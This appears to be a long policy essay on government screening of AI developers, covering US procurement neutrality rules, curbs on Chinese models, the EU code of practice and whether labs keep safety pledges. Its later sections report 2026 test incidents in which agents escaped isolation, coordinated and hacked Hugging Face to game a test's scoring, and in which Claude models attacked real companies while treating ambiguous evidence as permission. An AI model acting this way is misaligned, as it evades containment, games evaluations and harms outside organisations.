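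Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to obtain at least four things from suppliers:

- the developer's usage policy
- a summary, or "card", of the model's training, risks or test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, the content its safety filters block and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States and what the developer changed to comply with any other government's rules. A developer with many safeguards will therefore have more to explain. The guidance treats a safety filter as a possible source of bias, though officials won't necessarily hold the safeguards against the developer.

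The agency can terminate a contract for default if it identifies a breach and the supplier refuses to correct it, so a single biased answer would not normally end a contract. Vought also told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". That wording could help the government bring a fraud claim against a supplier that knowingly gave false information.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. It isn't binding for national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where feasible. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under free open-source licences, but they should still check those models before using them.

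Vought's guidance did not set a common test or pass mark. Writing in Lawfare, an American legal publication, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

One method Vought mentions is testing a model with pairs of matching political prompts. If the model writes a flattering poem about a senator from one party and refuses to write one about a senator from the other, it probably has a double standard. The method works less well when the facts favour one side. If two politicians make opposite claims about a vaccine and only one is right, a model that treats the claims equally would look neutral but fail the truth-seeking principle. An official working for an administration with its own political views then has to decide whether neutrality or truth-seeking matters more.

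### How agencies have applied it

GSA has mostly dropped the order's language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected strongly to its draft AI clause, including the section on "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version GSA issued in the autumn drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and nearly all mention of those principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty.

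GSA still kept considerable discretion. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. The clause gives some weight to safety in the ordinary sense, but suppliers cannot know beforehand how much political content the government will accept.

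The Pentagon took a more literal approach, basing its model wording on Trump's two principles. Its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent the wording out on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. Harper reports that Tenaglia told purchasing officials that complying with the White House directives was mandatory but that they could adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. Neither Harper nor Will mentions an agency ending a contract over a model's politics. So far the order has mainly changed contracts and paperwork, and it is hard to tell whether it has changed any model.

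### Country of origin as a shortcut

Officials who doubt that they can test a model's values may judge its developer by nationality instead. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees, argued for this in a report published on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers.

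The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". The committees' chairs wrote that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

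The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban would cover agencies' own systems and allow a few waivers. The chairs also recommend systematic tests of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Other businesses could keep using Chinese models, though the chairs hope better American ones will replace them.

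China's own standard is some of the best evidence that a model's origin is useful information for a buyer. It requires developers to train the model itself to give politically acceptable answers, so if they publish the same model for download, foreign users get that training too. The House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic, which an ordinary coding test would probably miss. Senator Tom Cotton similarly wrote that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", in a letter described in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

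But a model's origin is a crude measure of what a particular product will do. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, hosted in the United States, to summarise about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that American hosting greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The models' training could still bias them in favour of the Communist Party, but that bias would have few chances to appear in summaries of customer complaints.

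The chairs also accuse major Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their answers through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, the Chinese models learned some of their behaviour from American ones, and a single nationality may be too simple a label for a model that several companies helped to shape. The case against the Chinese models could still hold, because a developer can copy a model's skills and then add its own political training.

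Even that label can be hard to find. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A ban would depend on suppliers' honesty or on technical investigation, which is why the proposed bill of materials is useful.

The government already excludes some models by origin. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). GSA's clause is more flexible, requiring its main suppliers to pass foreign-control requirements down to open-weight models but not to fully open models whose developers also publish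 their code and training data. This exemption makes sense if the worry is what a foreign developer may have hidden, because outsiders can inspect much more of a fully open model.

Officials have also considered wider measures, including a trade blacklist for Chinese AI companies and an order making American firms liable for security breaches that involve Chinese models they host. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a complete ban on downloadable models would be almost impossible to enforce. A milder bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

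Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the House investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would be expected to quote critics of the investigation, but the experts are probably right about costs. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, though it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

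### What each screen measures

| Screen | What officials look at | Main weakness | What a developer loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | The model's answers, plus its training data and safeguards | Assessors decide what counts as harmful to the state | Permission to launch a public service in China |
| US neutrality rules | Mostly the supplier's documents, with optional government tests | No common test or pass mark | A federal contract |
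| Proposed US limits on Chinese models | The developer's nationality | It says little about a specific use, and suppliers can hide it | Federal work and sensitive infrastructure |

China's test comes closest to measuring how a model behaves, so it gives developers the clearest target. It is also the most intrusive, because it determines what the whole public may use. The American documents are easier to collect but less informative, since a supplier can describe a careful training process and still deliver a slanted model. Nationality is usually the easiest to check and the hardest to fake in an official register, but a developer can't change it through better safety practices. The proposed ban would apply even to a Chinese company that published an excellent safety framework and followed it.

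None of the three rewards a developer for having a safety-first mission. Anthropic would easily pass the nationality test, yet the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

### Selling to governments that disagree

Suppose someone asks a model how many people the Chinese army killed in Beijing in June 1989. A truthful answer would give the range of estimates, from hundreds to thousands, and explain why nobody knows the exact number. That answer would meet the American principle of truth-seeking, but a Chinese assessor would very likely mark it as harmful to the national image or list the question among those the model should refuse.

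No single model can satisfy both governments on that question, but a company can make two versions. It would have to train and test the Chinese version separately, updating its question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week. A large developer could afford this, while a small one might have to choose a market. The company would also have to explain to any US federal buyer who asked what it had changed for other governments.

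A second version helps a Chinese developer much less. Even if the developer removed every trace of political training from the model it sells abroad, it could still lose American federal work because of where it is based. It would then have little reason to make the change for the federal government, although private buyers might welcome it.

American developers face a smaller conflict at home. California may ask suppliers to explain their safeguards against harmful bias, and the federal guidance allows agencies to ask what a developer changed to comply with state rules. In principle, a developer can satisfy both by giving the same honest description, but a safeguard that reassures a California official could look like DEI to a federal one. China's standard also penalises discrimination by gender, age and belief, so Chinese regulators might approve of training that the White House regards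 with suspicion.

### Should a public service reflect the public's values?

The argument for screening, as in the Pentagon dispute, is that people accountable to voters, rather than a private company, should decide which values a government's AI reflects. Every model reflects some values, because its developer has to decide which sources to trust, what to refuse and how to handle questions on which citizens disagree. When a government uses the model on an official website, those decisions become part of how the state treats people.

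This is a good argument for letting a government choose how its own chatbot answers, but not how every chatbot in the country answers. The American order at least stays within that limit, because it applies only to federal purchases. It may still affect private users if a developer adjusts its main model to keep federal customers, since making one version is cheaper than making two.

The argument also depends on officials knowing what the public's values are. In China, the ruling party defines them without having to win a contested election, and several of its content bans protect the state rather than citizens. The US president does have to win one, but about half of voters usually prefer someone else. A standard that condemns "ideological dogmas" and gives only DEI as an example reflects one side of that divide. The next president could replace DEI with a different example, and developers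 would have to adjust again.

Vague rules also cause problems even when officials apply them honestly. A supplier that can lose a contract over "unsolicited ideological content", but does not know what counts as such, has good reason to make its model avoid difficult subjects. A benefits claimant who asks a factual question about abortion services or gender recognition might then get an evasive answer.

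A government can avoid much of the argument over screening by testing for things that people with different politics can check. It can require accurate answers about the law, the same treatment for matching requests from left and right, and a fair account of the main positions where citizens disagree. It can also publish its test questions after each round and let opposition politicians propose some of the next ones. People would still argue about which positions should be included, but developers would know the requirements and losing bidders could see why they lost.

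## Does signing safety commitments bring lighter regulation in Europe?

A developer can get easier treatment under the European Union's AI Act by signing the Act's voluntary code of practice, but not simply by having a safety-first mission. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission has said in advance what developers gain by signing, so this kind of favour is more open than a mayor's letter or an inspector's discretion.

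### What a signature changes

Signatories and non-signatories have the same legal duties. Under Article 53 of the Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

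Both articles let a developer rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". A developer that doesn't rely on one must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. A signatory can therefore use methods the Commission has already accepted, while other developers have to justify their own.

This advantage lasts only until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Developers that meet the standard will get a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission must accept that they have complied unless it can show otherwise. The Act gives no such presumption to developers that follow the code, so a signatory could, in principle, follow it and still break the law.

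Signing can also affect a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The article refers to commitments "made", whether or not the developer kept them, and leaves open whether they should reduce the fine. A signatory that tried honestly and fell short could ask for a reduction. If a signatory ignored the code, the Commission might treat the broken promise as a reason to fine it more.

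The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more "legal certainty and trust". The Commission's *General FAQ* on the code adds that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that non-signatories will have to report their compliance measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models.

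| | Developer that signs | Developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Follows a code the Commission has accepted | Has to justify its own methods |
| Routine supervision | The Commission mainly checks whether it keeps to the code | It reports its measures and may face more questions and tests |
| Gaps in the first year | The AI Office promised to assume good faith | No such promise |
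| Largest possible fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |

The promise of good faith was less valuable than it sounds, because it ran from August 2025 to August 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules.

The Commission bases its "increased trust" in signatories on their openness about how they comply. But it extends that trust when a company signs, before the company has had to disclose much.

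### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and consists mostly of specific tasks with deadlines.

A signatory has to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of adopting it. The framework must deal with four risks in particular:

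- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The company defines risk levels, usually in terms of what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards it will apply at each level. It also estimates when its models will reach the remaining levels.

Around the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too. The company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looks for suitable testers and can't find any.

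A signatory must file a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model may have been involved in a serious incident. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

These deadlines, unlike a mission statement, give officials something to check. The chapter includes one commitment that resembles a value, to promote a "healthy risk culture", but even for this it suggests evidence to look for, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns.

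The code's main weakness is that each company sets its own risk levels, decides which risks are acceptable, and can later change its mind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, although it had already signed the code. The code did not prevent this because it only requires signatories to record what they change in their frameworks and why. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the code also creates no new legal obligations. To fine a company that ignored it, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself.

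### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 1 August 2025). The Commission's page later listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The companies gave different reasons for signing. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. It presumably expected to be worse off if it didn't sign.

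Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it must prove by other means that it complies with the Act's rules in those areas.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires. That complaint is mainly legal and doesn't show that Meta is less careful than the companies that signed.

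An official would learn little from the list of signatories about which developer is the most safety-minded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the safety chapter, and so did xAI, which has a very different public image. But even a company that signs only to avoid trouble has to write the framework, arrange the outside tests and send in the reports.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

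The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. He describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

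Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use of the models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name any recipients, but said some developers had received no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

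In October she did name OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies had received binding requests as well. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Among other things, the Office asked whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

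The questions became more specific in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Any fine would probably be a long way off, because the Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's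 Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may be able to argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents, because under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the dispute, focuses on whether this exemption covers the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises what each side told Euronews.

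Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a developer has put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

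Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, which helps the Commission's case. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the escaped model was still at that stage, Article 55 may not have applied to it.

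The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not describe these unplanned break-ins, even though they involved an agent on the open internet.

Scannell seems to have the better reading of the text, because the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released a model or put it into service, not on whether the model has hurt anyone. The Commission has a better argument about its purpose. According to Recital 25, the exemption exists to support innovation and protect scientific freedom, and neither aim requires that developers be free to let their agents attack other companies.

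The Commission might have an easier case if the developer was already using the model in its own business. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market when a company uses it for internal work essential to a product or service it provides to others. An AI company may well use a new model this way before releasing it.

Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply. It isn't an admission that the Act does apply, because a company might notify the EU just to be safe.

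In the code, developers promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the Commission can't fine a company for failing to assess risks during development.

### Has signing softened the Commission's treatment?

Signing has not visibly brought OpenAI or Anthropic lighter regulation. Both companies signed the whole code and offered documents before they had to. The AI Office still sent them formal requests within weeks or months of gaining its powers, and it may soon open investigations. Virkkunen doesn't seem inclined to reward companies for talking about safety either. Asked about warnings from people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity, she told reporters that such statements could be part of the marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should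 not sell it.

None of this breaks the Commission's promises to signatories. It offered them a simpler way to prove compliance and said it would monitor how well they kept to the code, but it didn't offer to overlook a break-in. If signing earned a developer leniency after a serious incident, companies would have a reason to sign and then take less care.

If signatories are getting lighter treatment, it is more likely to be in routine supervision, where outsiders can't easily see it. The best hint of this is Virkkunen's remark in August that some developers avoided a safety request because they had been in close contact with the Commission. In the code's first year, the AI Office had offered close collaboration specifically to signatories, so signing may have helped some companies indirectly. But the Commission has not said which developers avoided the request, and a non-signatory could also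 have kept in close contact.

A fair test would compare how the Commission treats a signatory and a non-signatory after similar incidents. The Commission has published too little about its requests for anyone to make this comparison yet.

### Paperwork and large firms

One objection to the code is that it rewards companies for good paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks and signed the safety chapter, and their agents still broke into other organisations' systems. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about test results and the computing power a company has used. The Commission's own scientific advisers have expressed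 concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article.

The Commission can check companies' claims by demanding documents and testing models itself, and it can fine companies that give misleading answers or refuse access to a model. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These powers help only if the Commission uses them, because a regulator that relies mostly on companies' reports will end up rewarding the companies that write the best reports.

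The other objection is that the code suits large companies. A framework costs roughly the same to write whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it burdens a small company relatively more. Large developers may also have had more influence on the text. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers got workshops with the drafters that other participants did not.

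In the code's defence, any provider can sign it at any time, as the Commission states in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and its FAQ. Small European developers such as Pleias have signed it, as have Google and Microsoft. The most expensive duties are in the safety chapter, and a company that can afford to train one of the world's most capable models can probably afford the reporting that chapter requires.

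Small developers may have more to gain from signing than large ones. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine of €15 million is three-quarters of a year's sales, whereas a company with a turnover above €500 million can be fined at most 3% of its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand the full amount from a small company. But a small developer with few lawyers would benefit from knowing in advance which methods the Commission will accept.

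## Do developers act on the values they state?

A developer that signs the European code makes promises that a regulator can at least ask about. A government that favours a developer for its values takes a greater risk, because it relies on the company to do what it says when nobody can make it. The evidence on whether companies do this goes back to 2023, when the leading AI companies made a set of promises to the White House.

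### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. The commitments included having testers attack their models before release, protecting the models from theft and publishing what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

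In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the academic researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the White House's wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

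The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one question out of 30, and the two scorers had at first disagreed on about a quarter of all the answers, so the order of the top two means very little. An official going by Anthropic's reputation for safety would rightly have expected it to score well above average, but would not have expected from that reputation that OpenAI would do just as well.

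The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They also did badly, at 34%, on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Their best average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but that figure is inflated because companies without models that generate sound or images passed by default.

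All these scores depend on what companies choose to publish. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing or may not have disclosed what it did. Companies have decent reasons to keep the security of their model weights secret, and one with excellent but secret defences would score the same as one with none. Wang and colleagues could also be too generous, because they gave credit for a good step even when the company undermined it elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

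The scores also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments to begin with. If so, those companies mostly promised what they already did, and their scores are weak evidence of whether they keep promises that go against their interests.

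The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and a panel of outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest of the eight, each with a C+. Experts can notice contradictions that yes-or-no questions miss, but they rely largely on the same company documents, and their grades also reflect their own views about what a safe company would do.

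### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

A scorecard describes a company at one date, and the company can change its promises afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example because the company keeps the old versions online. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed safeguards called ASL-3 before they were ready. These safeguards protect against theft of the model and against misuse, mainly for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026.

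| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model on release lacks the safeguards it needs | Anthropic finds interim measures that give the same assurance, or withdraws the model and substitutes a weaker one | Anthropic publishes a report on the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |
| Security is too weak to protect the weights | Anthropic finds interim measures or deletes the weights | Anthropic keeps at least its existing protections, and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
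| A model in training is as capable as one that needs better security | Anthropic pauses training until the security is in place | Anthropic delays only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have contained the risk and it has not |
| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards in some circumstances | Anthropic may go ahead, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |

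Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because of a footnote that GovAI calls an "escape clause". In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic could therefore already carry on in the situation it later gave as its reason for revising the policy. The main change is that Anthropic used to promise strict safeguards unless its rivals fell short, and now promises more modest ones unless its rivals improve or it pulls ahead of them.

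The new conditions for a delay are hard to meet, and Anthropic itself decides whether they are met. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it would need "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this was always true and doesn't commit it to anything.

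Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost, but competition was only part of its explanation. In its announcement, it also said that its tests had proved too ambiguous. Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials didn't settle the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Without clear proof of danger, Anthropic had little chance of persuading other companies or a sceptical government to act. Some of the protection it might have needed at higher levels was also beyond any single company. It cites a RAND report that describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance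 easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Two researchers who analysed the new policy for GovAI also had a negative view at first. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences.

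GovAI is probably right that an honest, weak commitment is better than a strong one that the company will not keep. But that does not help an official who relied on the strong one. If Anthropic meant the promise in 2023, it lasted only until keeping it seemed likely to hurt the company. If Anthropic always expected to use the exception, many people misunderstood the promise and the company did not correct them.

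Anthropic kept the part of its promise that came due. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has not lowered them. But it narrowed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. The earlier text exempted the company from defending against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and version 2.2 extended the exemption to sophisticated insiders of any kind. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It had done something similar in 2024, when it published a list of its own small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Few companies would have volunteered that list, and there was a reasonable case for each change, but when Anthropic's practice didn't match its policy, it often changed the policy.

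Google dropped a promise more abruptly. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. Google and Anthropic have quite different images, but they loosened their promises within about a year of each other and gave much the same reason.

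### The 2026 break-ins

A developer can depart from its stated values deliberately, by rewriting a policy, or unintentionally. In 2026, models from at least four developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. None of the developers wanted this, so the incidents are poor evidence of whether a company is sincere and better evidence of whether it succeeds in being careful when it means to be.

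The largest case was at OpenAI, which was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking problems in July when some of them attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the test problems were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass anyway.

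OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026) gives this timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

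OpenAI then let outside investigators in, on terms that it largely controlled. Three researchers spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to certain dates and questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and it could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment and says the report notes anything important that OpenAI cut. But the investigators also write that, while drafting, they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This unusually frank admission suggests that their findings are reliable within the limits OpenAI set.

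Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three break-ins of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found them by searching about 141,000 test records. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic's testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One Claude model wrongly identified a real company as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it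 identified them as real.

Anthropic's first explanation understated its models' fault. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence became unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the possible harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, and TechSpot quotes it as conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

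Anthropic had previously listed cyber operations as a capability it was assessing, but GovAI noticed that version 3.0 of the scaling policy, released in February, no longer mentioned them. Five months later, the company reported break-ins. Keeping the category might well not have prevented them, since the immediate cause was a badly configured test. But the revised policy would have been a poor guide to where Anthropic would get into trouble.

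An important qualification to Anthropic's assessment is that the models were running without the filters against cyberattacks that the company puts on its released products. Anthropic tested those filters on the records and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The break-ins are therefore better evidence of how the company ran its experiments than of what an ordinary customer would get.

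### What AISI found

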